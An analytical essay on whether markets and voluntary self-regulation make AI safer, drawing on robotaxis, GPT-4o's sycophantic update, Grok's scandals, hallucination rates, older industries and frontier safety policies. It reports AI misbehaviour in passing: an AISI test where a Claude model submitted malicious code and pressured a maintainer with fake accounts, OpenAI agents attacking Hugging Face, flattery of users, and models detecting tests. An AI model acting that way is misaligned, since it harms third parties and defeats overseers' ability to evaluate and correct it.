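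On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways after three of them drove into an active construction zone and another tried to get past police cars that were slowing traffic (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Similar incidents had occurred in May. Waymo's impressive safety comparison excludes freeways, so it couldn't have revealed this problem. Before the cars can return, the company must prove that they can handle construction zones and emergency scenes (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Waymo also restricted freeway driving in its other markets, although California had no power to order that.

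In both cases, the people most at risk were outside the car. A passenger whose taxi passes a school bus gets home a little sooner and may not notice. Meanwhile, Waymo completed about 1.53 million rides in California in September, its busiest month there (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*), though nearly half its miles carried no passenger, so the service may be popular without being profitable. The risk to people outside the car is an ordinary externality, and a regulator had to deal with it, even at the company with the best record in the industry.

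The self-driving cases mostly support the weak version of the optimists' claim, in which markets and regulators work together. They are less informative about language models, because a state can take away a robotaxi company's permit within weeks of an accident, but developers don't need a comparable permit to offer a chatbot.

### Did safety sell Claude?

Among developers of language models, Anthropic is the optimists' best example. It went public on November 19, 2026, and was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, up from $183 billion the previous December and $380 billion in February, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). A developer can evidently spend heavily on safety and still make its investors rich, but it isn't clear whether Anthropic's value rose because of its safety work.

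Of the customers Kahn describes, only Salesforce's clients gave security as their reason for choosing Claude, and independent safety tests supported their view. The design software company Figma chose Claude for a new product because its code was "consistently impressive". IBM liked that it could work with old programming languages that banks still depend on. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, used Claude in its office software because it was better with spreadsheets and presentations. Novo Nordisk's system cut the time to compile a clinical trial report from at least 12 weeks to about 15 minutes.

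Surveys of buyers don't settle the question either. Menlo Ventures' *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* gave Anthropic about a third of the business market, compared with a quarter for OpenAI and a fifth for Google. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, and OpenAI disputes the figures. The survey put Anthropic's share of the market for writing code at 42%, twice OpenAI's, so its lead was largest in the task at which Claude was best. It also found that only 11% of businesses had changed supplier in the previous year. If most customers stay, a developer whose model becomes less safe may not lose many of them, at least for a while.

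A better test would be a long period in which Claude was the more secure model but no longer the best at coding. This nearly happened in November 2025, when new models from OpenAI and Google beat Claude on some coding tests. But before the end of the month, Anthropic released a model that returned Claude to the top of most rankings, so its customers never had to choose between security and coding ability.

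The distinction may also be partly false, since buyers who pay for code that does what they asked are paying for some safety too. But Dario Amodei has described safety work as a burden. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*, quotes him as saying that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and made things harder for itself with "all this safety stuff". This suggests that customers do not pay for all of the safety work.

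Anthropic's caution has also hurt it politically. In 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused it of exaggerating the dangers to win regulations that would suit it. The public doesn't seem to choose AI products based on how much it trusts them. *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which more than three quarters of Americans said they trust AI only rarely or sometimes, while their use of it keeps rising. Gioino thinks Anthropic's warnings impress engineers, business buyers and investors, who were already inclined to trust it.

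*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a July test in which Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Investors bought the shares only weeks after the report came out.

### The model that flattered its users

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that most people used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users. It praised their bad ideas, agreed with their doubts and encouraged their anger. Three days later the company began to withdraw it.

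OpenAI explained what had gone wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It had added ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes to the signals used to train the model. Users tend to vote for answers that agree with them. Together with other changes, the votes weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check.

OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. The results of its standard tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. It chose to follow the users' approval despite the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

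Optimists can fairly cite those three days, because embarrassment was enough to make OpenAI withdraw the update without any law requiring it. But customers' approval also caused the problem, first in training and then in the decision to release. Complaints worked because the flattery was so crude that people shared examples as jokes. If it had been slightly more subtle, users might have kept approving of it.

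The reaction to GPT-5 suggests that people did want an agreeable chatbot. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it had trained to flatter people less. Many users were upset, some because they felt they had lost a friend, and within days the company gave paying customers the old model back. Some users may have wanted it only for its writing, but customers still pushed a developer to bring back a model with a known fault.

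Narayanan and Kapoor describe a similar pressure in social media, where TikTok's success led its competitors to add more recommendations to their feeds. OpenAI has another reason to hold people's attention now that it has started showing adverts to ChatGPT's free users and to subscribers on its cheapest plan.

### What Grok's scandals cost

xAI's chatbot Grok provides a harsher test, because its failures have been repeated and very public. In May 2025 it started to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions. In July came the "MechaHitler" episode. This time xAI apologised and explained that instructions meant to make Grok's replies engaging had led it to echo extremist posts on X, Musk's social network.

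The company briefly lost some business over that episode. Wired reported in August 2025 that a plan to offer Grok to US government agencies had collapsed because of it. In September, the agency that handles government purchasing announced a deal with xAI after all.

The next scandal, around the start of 2026, hurt more people. Users of X discovered that Grok would edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to remove most of their clothes, and they posted the results publicly. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain, the European Union and California opened investigations. X first limited the image tool to paying subscribers, which restricted the abuse but also made the tool a paid feature. About a week later, under growing pressure from governments, X blocked such edits of real people altogether.

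Investors hardly seemed to mind. In the first week of January, while the images were spreading, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion, $5 billion more than its target. In February, Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion. Neither figure reliably measures the damage, because Musk controlled both sides of the sale and investors in the funding round were presumably paying for data centres and future models. xAI might have been worth more without the scandals, and cautious businesses may have quietly bought from someone else.

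The market did so little about the images because the women in the photographs weren't xAI's customers, while the people who asked for the edits often were. Most of the pressure came from governments, as it did with the school buses.

### Some models still guess far more than others

On at least one important measure, the leading developers' error rates have not converged. If buyers punished unreliable models, one might expect those rates to be fairly close together, because the makers of the worst models would have copied the best or lost their customers.

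Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tests them on difficult factual questions in AA-Omniscience. A model can give an answer or respond "I don't know." The company then calculates how often the model gave a wrong answer, rather than "I don't know," on the questions it didn't get right. The results below come from two of the company's reports from autumn 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*. The last column is an illustration that assumes each model answers half the questions correctly.

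| Model | Developer | How often it guesses when it doesn't know | Wrong answers per 100 questions, if it knows 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 59% | 29.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 50% | 25 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 11% | 5.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% | 2 |

A high guessing rate doesn't always mean many wrong answers, because a model that knows more has fewer chances to guess. But a model that guesses on 59% of the questions it can't answer would need to know about 97 of every 100 answers to get only 2 wrong.

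The information problem can't fully explain these results, which is awkward for the optimists. Anyone can look up the rates, and Google has shown that a low rate is possible. Yet OpenAI's model had the highest rate of the four and still came second in the testing firm's overall ranking. Anthropic tells business customers that its models rarely make things up, but its model guessed half the time.

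Part of the reason may be the way developers compete. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, point out that the usual tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know." A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns none. If a wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would average −0.8 points. Buyers who choose the model with the highest score on these tests are therefore rewarding guessing without meaning to.

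These results can be read more favourably. Businesses often connect a model to their own documents or to a search engine, so how it answers obscure questions from memory may matter little to them. The tests also ran the developers' models at different settings, and one season's results can't show whether the gap is closing. A hospital that cared about this fault could already buy a model that rarely has it, which would count as the market working, although only for customers who know to ask about the fault.

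### Two companies that held something back

Giving up money or performance for safety is stronger evidence of a company's motives than advertising its caution. Two decisions in 2026 come close to such a sacrifice.

In April, Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, but gave it to selected organisations to find and fix weaknesses in their own software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The group found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was less sure how much better the model was at finding flaws.

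In June, Anthropic put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. These safeguards had a smaller but more lasting drawback, since people with innocent requests would sometimes get a worse answer than they had paid for.

Nobody outside the company knows how much revenue it lost in those months. The loss can't have done much lasting harm, given what investors paid for the shares in November. Withholding the model may even have helped, because announcing that a model is too dangerous to sell is strong advertising for its abilities. If so, caution can be profitable, but in this way only for a company with a remarkable model to withhold.

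In October, the Chinese developer Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the possible improvement and still released a model far better at hacking than its last one.

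Moonshot had a particular reason to act during training. In November it published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Once people have downloaded the weights, no developer can add a safeguard to those copies or take them back. Customers don't appear to have punished Moonshot for acting during training. Sebastian Raschka reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that in early December the model led all models with public weights on one of Artificial Analysis's rankings. That is mildly encouraging, but most customers lost little, since they have no use for a model that attacks computers.

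Both decisions mainly concerned misuse, so they don't show what a developer would give up to stop a model from acting against its maker's wishes. Progress on that problem is harder to demonstrate to customers and might require a much longer delay.

### A short record without a catastrophe

The evidence consists of perhaps a dozen episodes at fewer than ten companies, and almost every one has more than one plausible cause. Cruise lost its permits but also had a strong competitor, and Anthropic's product offered good code as well as caution. People also remember these episodes because they were dramatic. News outlets would probably never report that a company had quietly dropped a risky feature after a customer complained, or shipped one because nobody did, and there is no way to know which happens more often.

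The record is least informative about the most serious dangers. Waymo's cars have had 3 serious crashes over a distance in which average human drivers would have had 58, a difference too large to be luck. The risk of an AI catastrophe can't be measured this way. If ten developers each had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe every year, there would still be a 13% chance that none of them caused one in four years. At 1% a year, the chance would be 67%. Developers could therefore easily have avoided a catastrophe so far even if the risk were one that no other industry would tolerate.

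The closest recorded case to a loss of control is the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI learned of it from Hugging Face. Hugging Face survived and could complain, and OpenAI could pause its training and look for the fault. The market's usual way of correcting mistakes depends on all of these conditions.

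## What made other industries safer?

The optimists claim that companies make their products safer because accidents cost them money, then agree on shared standards, and then governments turn those standards into law. Several older industries have gone through all of these stages, most in a different order. Laws often came before shared standards, usually after a disaster and sometimes because companies asked for them.

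### Steamboats needed two laws

Exploding steamboat boilers led to the first federal safety law in the United States, in 1838. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) compared records of explosions on the western rivers, chiefly the Mississippi and its tributaries, with the distance that passengers and crew travelled. It estimated that explosions per mile fell by about 90% between 1825 and 1852.

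Most of this improvement seems to have had little to do with the law. Mechanics gradually learned to make parts more precisely, and owners bought better equipment. For example, a boat's water pumps used to run off its main drive shaft, so they stopped whenever the boat docked. Crews kept the fire going to save time, so the water in the boiler ran low and the overheated metal could burst. In the years before 1852, many owners installed a separate pump that worked while the boat stood still. An owner could lose the whole boat in an explosion, so the optimists' first claim would predict this investment.

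But traffic grew about fortyfold over the same period. By these estimates, explosions on the western rivers killed about 30 people in 1825 and about 240 in 1852, even though travel had become much safer per mile.

Congress passed a steamboat safety law in 1838, after the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people, but the law had no measurable effect. Inspectors' only pay was the $5 that boat owners gave them for each inspection, and the law didn't tell them what to check. It also made an explosion evidence of negligence, but few victims sued, partly because a typical owner had no assets that a court could seize to pay damages.

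A second law, in 1852, was much stricter. The government now paid the inspectors, who had to test each boiler every year with water at one and a half times its working pressure. They could order changes at any time, and they licensed engineers and pilots. From 1853 to 1860, explosions per mile averaged a little over a third of the rate Langlois and colleagues projected from the earlier trend. Better water gauges were spreading at about the same time, so the law may not explain the whole drop. But Langlois and colleagues also tested four nearby years as the date of the drop, and 1852 fit the data best.

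Some steamboat owners wanted parts of the 1852 law, including the licences. One possible reason is a collective action problem, in which no owner wanted to pay for a skilled engineer while rivals hired cheap ones.

Government research may have done more for safety than either law. In the 1830s, the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia used a federal grant to blow up test boilers in a quarry. The institute disproved a popular theory that boilers exploded because the water inside them turned into hydrogen. But it printed only 500 separate copies of its report, and boatmen remained confused about what caused explosions until the government circulated long extracts in 1849.

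### Planes, and cars before and after 1966

Early in aviation's history, people with a commercial interest in flying pushed the US government to set safety standards, according to *The First Federal Regulator for Aviation*, a history by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Congress responded with the Air Commerce Act of 1926, under which the government licensed pilots, certified aircraft and investigated accidents. The FAA says elsewhere that industry leaders believed aeroplanes couldn't reach their full commercial potential without federal regulation.

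Airlines had good reason to worry, because frightened people don't buy tickets. Only 20% of Americans were willing to fly in the 1950s, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied other dangerous industries after the 2010 spill. At that time there were 14 or 15 major accidents a year. By 1991 airlines operated at least ten times as many flights but had only four or five.

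Worldwide, one airline passenger died for every 350,000 boardings in 1968–77, compared with one for every 13.7 million in 2018–22, according to MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*. Arnold Barnett, who calculated these figures with a colleague, credits better technology, extensive training and the work of regulators and accident investigators. Passengers in the least safe group of countries were still 36.5 times as likely to die per boarding as those in the safest group. Airlines everywhere buy planes from the same few manufacturers, so the planes probably explain little of this gap. Oversight may explain more, though the countries also differ in wealth, airports and other ways.

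Airlines rarely compete on safety in public. By the 1930s, Gioino recounts, they kept even mountains and night flying out of their adverts, because any hint of danger might put people off. They needed the public to trust flying in general, which may be why they were willing to accept rules that bound them all.

In the early decades of the car, people didn't consider safety the manufacturer's responsibility, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. American road deaths per mile nevertheless fell by two thirds between the mid-1920s and 1957, according to figures that Langlois and colleagues reproduce. The rate then fell by only 8% in the ten years to 1967.

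In 1966 Congress gave the federal government the power to set safety standards for new cars. Deaths per mile fell by 39% between 1967 and 1977, and by another 21% in the following decade. Congress also lowered speed limits in 1974 to save fuel, which explains some of the decline. Still, cars and steamboats both became safer for decades without effective federal regulation, then improved faster once it was in place, which fits the weak version of the optimists' claim better than the strong one.

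### Nuclear companies that inspect each other

American nuclear power is probably the best example of an industry policing itself. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By December, the companies that ran the country's nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to improve safety. They had realised that an accident at any plant would hurt all of them. INPO's founding chairman said, "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee" (quoted in Barnett and King, *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, 2008).

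About thirty years later, the oil spill commission described how INPO worked. Every two years, a team of about 20 people, many on loan from other nuclear companies, inspected each site. The process took five or six weeks. INPO then graded the site from 1 (best) to 5, and its president revealed all the grades to the companies' chief executives in private. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain why on the spot. The industry's insurer charged lower premiums for plants with good grades, and a company that left INPO would have risked losing its insurance.

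INPO also had a powerful regulator behind it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors. From 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including employees asleep on the job, but the company's response didn't satisfy them. The Commission ordered the plant to shut down, and INPO criticised the plan for reopening it so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs.

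The industry's rate of radiation accidents fell to a sixth of its 1980s level, and automatic emergency shutdowns also became much less common. INPO's contribution is hard to measure because every company belonged to it, leaving no outsiders for comparison. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, has accused INPO of lax inspections at some plants and asked whether it can be impartial when the industry pays for it. Fear of huge damages can't explain much of the improvement, because federal law limits what a nuclear operator has to pay after an accident.

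### Chemical companies that graded themselves

The chemical industry also organised itself after a disaster. In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1989 the main American trade association created Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that all its members had to join. It had more than 100 recommended practices but no targets for cutting pollution. Each company assessed its own progress, and the programme did not require outside checks. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members, but by the time of the first major study it had never expelled one for breaking the rules.

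King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether this worked. They studied 3,606 factories, belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. American factories had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government, which made the comparison possible:

1. They weighted 246 chemicals by how toxic they were, so that a pound of the most dangerous counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the mildest.
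2. They calculated how much pollution to expect from a factory of a given size in a given branch of the industry, and measured how far each factory was above or below that.
3. They averaged the results for each company and compared how quickly members and non-members improved.

Members didn't improve faster than non-members. In the simplest comparison they improved more slowly, but that difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox accounted for fixed differences between companies. King and Lenox also found that companies that polluted more than similar companies were more likely to join, perhaps because they had the most to learn or because they wanted to benefit from the programme's reputation.

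The industry as a whole cut its toxic releases by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members continued at their old pace. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that the improvement came mainly from public pressure and more efficient production. King and Lenox acknowledge that the study has weaknesses. For example, members might have reported their pollution more fully at the start, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

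Voluntary rules seem to have worked better for accidents than for pollution, perhaps because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and appears in the news, whereas the neighbours breathe most of the fumes. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for the fact that companies chose whether to join the programme. They found that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents. Both results suggest that the programme reduced accidents.

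Responsible Care also protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found that before Bhopal, an average accident at a chemical plant lowered the share prices of other companies in the same line of business by about 0.3%. The drop was about 1.1% after Bhopal and negligible after Responsible Care began. They think the effect shrank because members became more open with the public and helped each other deal with accidents. A less generous possibility, which King and Lenox had raised earlier, is that a trade association can protect its members "by working to influence perception rather than the problem itself".

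### Cheating under regulation

Even an industry with strict rules can have serious failures. From 2008 to 2015, Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests with software that reduced a diesel car's pollution only when it detected a test. Researchers noticed the difference by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. Drivers had no easy way to notice the cheating and little reason to mind it, because other people breathed most of the pollution. This is a worrying precedent for AI because some models can also detect when they are being tested.

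In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed because of faults in a flight control system, killing 346 people. The companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says that Boeing's managers knew about the faults and played them down. It points out that Boeing and Volkswagen remain giants of highly competitive industries and concludes that cutting corners can make a company more competitive.

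This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the market will remove careless companies, but both companies paid enormous settlements for their carelessness. Boeing was also partly protected from its customers' anger, because Airbus, the only other large manufacturer of such planes, had a long waiting list. Regulators did ground the 737 MAX, but only after the second crash. Barnett's figure for 2018–22 includes both crashes and is still the lowest on record, so aviation as a whole continued to become safer.

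The 737 MAX also exposed a weakness in how the FAA oversees manufacturers. The FAA lacks enough experts, so it lets some of the manufacturers' employees approve technical work on its behalf. In 2011, the oil spill commission had called a version of this arrangement a good example of industry and government sharing experts. After the crashes, congressional investigators concluded that the FAA had delegated too much to Boeing.

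Social media has had neither strict rules nor obvious accidents. When a teenager becomes depressed after years of scrolling, it is hard to tell what part the app played. Research on such harms remains inconclusive, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. Narayanan and Kapoor add that society has had more than a century to work out what it expects of transport companies, but far less time to do so for social media.

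### When safety paid

Companies had the strongest reason to be careful when an accident was easy to see, happened quickly and had an obvious source, as when a boiler burst. Pollution from a chemical plant or a diesel car often met none of these conditions, because it did its damage slowly and mixed with pollution from elsewhere.

Companies also had a reason to watch each other when an accident at one hurt the rest. Barnett and King cite 1985 research on product recalls, which found that when a drug company recalled a product, the shares of 50 rivals fell by 1% on average. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost even more than the company with the faulty cars. But a shared reputation is also a kind of externality. The careless company bears only part of the loss it causes, so the industry has a motive to make rules that its individual members lack a motive to obey.

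Inspectors made the difference when they had the power to punish. Steamboat inspectors achieved little while their income depended on the owners they inspected, and much more once the government paid them and they could order changes. INPO was backed by a regulator that could close a plant, but Responsible Care had no such backing. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders" who can investigate companies and penalise them. King adds in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that successful programmes also have ways to revise their own rules.

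An outside check isn't enough by itself, though. From 2005, Responsible Care required its members to get independent certification. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) studied 1,136 factories between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no statistically significant effect on accidents. The certifiers may have had too little power, or members may have already made the easy improvements.

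### Is AI one more technology?

Optimists often point out that people have feared new technologies before. In a public debate in 2023, Yann LeCun mentioned old warnings about the printing press and trains, which now look silly. On this view, today's fears about AI will probably look silly too.

The printing press and trains are on the list because the warnings about them turned out to be wrong. People also warned about asbestos and leaded petrol, and they were right. Judging a new technology only by those that became safe is survivorship bias. The bias is even harder to avoid for a technology that could kill everyone, because no one would survive to record that the warnings were right.

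This objection refutes LeCun's argument, but it doesn't show that AI is dangerous. It weakens the evidence from steamboats and chemical plants much less. The 1852 law seems to have reduced steamboat explosions where the 1838 law had not, and that comparison would be just as informative if steamboats had been unusually safe or unusually dangerous.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a better case for treating AI as a normal technology. They think regulation can prevent a race to the bottom in AI, as it did in older industries. They note in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that aviation regulators have already held AI to the same safety standards as other equipment on planes. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. If they are right, the main task is to make the uses that resemble social media more like those that resemble transport, by collecting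 evidence early and making companies more open about what they do.

Critics also point out that all these industries learned from accidents they survived, which is a stronger objection than survivorship bias. Thousands of people died in steamboat explosions before Congress passed an effective law. Aviation had a dozen or more major accidents a year while investigators worked out how to prevent them. If an AI system permanently escaped human control, nobody could investigate the failure and write a better rule.

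Optimists can answer that some industries learned quickly, and from accidents that were far from the worst possible. Three Mile Island caused no known deaths, yet the nuclear industry set up INPO within nine months. The US Navy, which lost about one submarine every three years outside combat between 1915 and 1963, acted even faster. After the nuclear submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people on board, the Navy set up a new safety system in 54 days. Almost half a century later, the oil spill commission reported that no submarine certified under that system had been lost. But the Navy had no competitors and could order its shipyards to comply.

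The oil industry shows how easily companies can ignore an accident that happens to someone else. After an explosion destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea in 1988, Britain required oil companies to show in detail how they would manage the dangers of each platform. American regulators wanted companies to adopt similar safety systems, but the industry's main trade association resisted for years. The United States made them mandatory only in 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon disaster, although many of the same companies already used such systems in the North Sea.

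The commission thought oil companies could set up their own version of INPO, but not an exact copy. Nuclear companies ran a small number of known designs at fixed sites, while oil companies used more varied technology that kept changing, and might not want inspectors to see their trade secrets. AI developers have the same problems, and more reason than nuclear companies to fear that a rival will get ahead. The government could also refuse to let oil companies drill offshore unless they joined, but American AI developers don't need similar permission to train a model.

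## Have AI developers set common safety standards, and do they keep them?

AI developers started agreeing on shared safety rules sooner than nuclear operators and chemical companies, which did so after disasters. In July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT appeared, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to President Biden's White House. They promised to test their models for dangerous behaviour before release, protect the models' weights from theft, share information about risks and publish what each model could and couldn't do. Nine more companies had joined by the following summer.

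The promises were easy to make because they were vague. A company could keep the promise about testing by spending either a week or a year on it, and the government had no penalty for a company that did no testing.

In the same month, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, which Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. ("Frontier" models are the most capable ones at any given time.) Its members publish advice on testing, and in 2025 they agreed to tell each other about threats and weaknesses they discover in their models. This addresses the worry that developers will keep good safety methods to themselves. But the Forum doesn't inspect or grade its members the way INPO inspects and grades nuclear plants.

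At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, made more specific promises. Each said it would publish a policy on severe risks by the next summit, in February 2025. The policy would name the level of risk the company considered intolerable and explain how the company would stay below it. Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't stay below that level.

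Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy in September 2023, and by December 2025 the testing organisation METR had counted twelve companies with one. So the optimists are right that developers can produce something like a shared standard without a law. Governments have encouraged this. The declaration from the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 stressed "industry-led voluntary measures", MeriTalk reported, whereas the first summit's declaration, in 2023, had concentrated on safety and fair access.

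### From a test to a safeguard

The policies differ in their details, but most work roughly like this:

1. The developer lists abilities that could lead to a catastrophe, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.
2. For each ability, it describes a threshold beyond which a model would be too dangerous to release with ordinary safeguards.
3. It decides in advance which extra safeguards a model beyond the threshold will need.
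4. It tests new models, often using versions without the usual refusals, to find out what they can do at their best.
5. If a model has reached the threshold, or the tests can't rule this out, the developer adds the safeguards before release. If it can't, it holds the model back.

Anthropic went through these steps with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its threshold was the ability to significantly help people with only a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make such weapons. In one test, the company asked people to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had Claude scored 63%. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, which was enough under its policy to require stronger safeguards.

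Anthropic then added two kinds of safeguard. Separate AI systems watched conversations as they happened and blocked those that seemed to be about making such weapons. The company also made the model's weights harder to steal, for example by limiting how fast data could leave the computers that held them. If the weights filled two terabytes and the limit were ten megabytes a second, a thief would need more than two days to copy them, during which someone might detect the theft.

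OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar thresholds for biological weapons, so a model that worried one company would probably worry the other. OpenAI has two levels, "High" and "Critical". It requires safeguards before release for models that reach High, and during development for models that reach Critical. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels".

But each developer chooses its own threshold, designs the test and marks the result. The thresholds also contain words such as "significantly", so two honest companies could test the same model and disagree about whether it had passed. Steps 4 and 5 work best for dangers that a model can demonstrate on request. Developers can score a test of whether someone can draft a weapons plan, but they have no comparable score for whether a model would try to escape their control, especially if the model can recognise the test.

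### How many promises did they keep?

Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, used a detailed rubric to score 16 companies on whether public evidence showed that they had kept the eight commitments of 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 52%.

The companies did worst on the promise to protect model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the other five averaged about 54%. This was arguably the most important promise for national security, since a thief with the weights can remove the safeguards the developer trained into the model.

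The eleven companies that scored zero may still have protected their weights, because Wang and colleagues could score only what companies disclosed, and a company may have good reasons not to publish security details that could help attackers. But outsiders couldn't tell whether these companies were keeping their word. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies that make public commitments also publish evidence of how they meet them, in a form that others can check.

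The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI and organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause, publishes a harsher set of grades in its AI Safety Index. It collects public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire, and a panel of outside experts awards American-style letter grades. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and DeepSeek got a D, and Alibaba a D−. No company got higher than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that is much smarter than people.

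In the White House study, Wang and colleagues checked whether companies had done what they promised, while the index's panel judged whether what they did was good enough. A company could keep every promise and still get a D because it had promised too little. The institute's views are well known, and a panel chosen by the Frontier Model Forum might have graded more generously. But the ranking seems believable, and three companies scored well above the others, which suggests that shared promises haven't produced shared practice.

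Individual cases show how the promises gave way:

- **Google** released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without the usual report on its safety tests. It called the release experimental and published a short report about three weeks later. In August, 60 British members of parliament signed an open letter accusing it of breaking its Seoul commitments, which Google denied.
- **xAI** published only a draft policy by the Seoul deadline. It said it would finish the policy by May 2025, but took until August. In between, it released Grok 4 without a safety report.
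- **OpenAI** promised in July 2023 to give a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to that, and OpenAI disbanded it the same month.

Companies that promised a document mostly produced it eventually. They found it harder to keep promises that used computing power or could delay a launch. We would expect this if companies weigh what they would lose by breaking a promise against what they would lose by keeping it. Journalists can also easily spot a missing document, whereas the failure to provide promised computing power became public only because people who knew about it talked.

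People can also disagree about what a voluntary safety policy requires. Courts or regulators settle such disputes over laws, but a company interprets its own voluntary policy. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own policy required for models with a high level of hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work by themselves for long periods, and that the policy's wording was ambiguous.

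### When a promise depends on what rivals do

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause about competitors to its policy, the Preparedness Framework. If another developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards", OpenAI might adjust its own requirements. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that this didn't meaningfully increase the overall danger, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

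Anthropic's October 2024 policy already had a similar footnote. Under it, the company might lower its requirements if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without proper safeguards, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk.

This reasoning is fairly good for misuse. Someone who wants help with a weapon will use whichever model doesn't refuse, so one developer's safeguards achieve little once an equally capable model is available without any. The reasoning works much less well for loss of control. If each unsafe system has an independent 1% chance of escaping its developer, releasing a second one raises the chance that at least one escapes from 1% to almost 2%. The second developer adds almost as much danger as the first, so its rival's carelessness doesn't justify its own.

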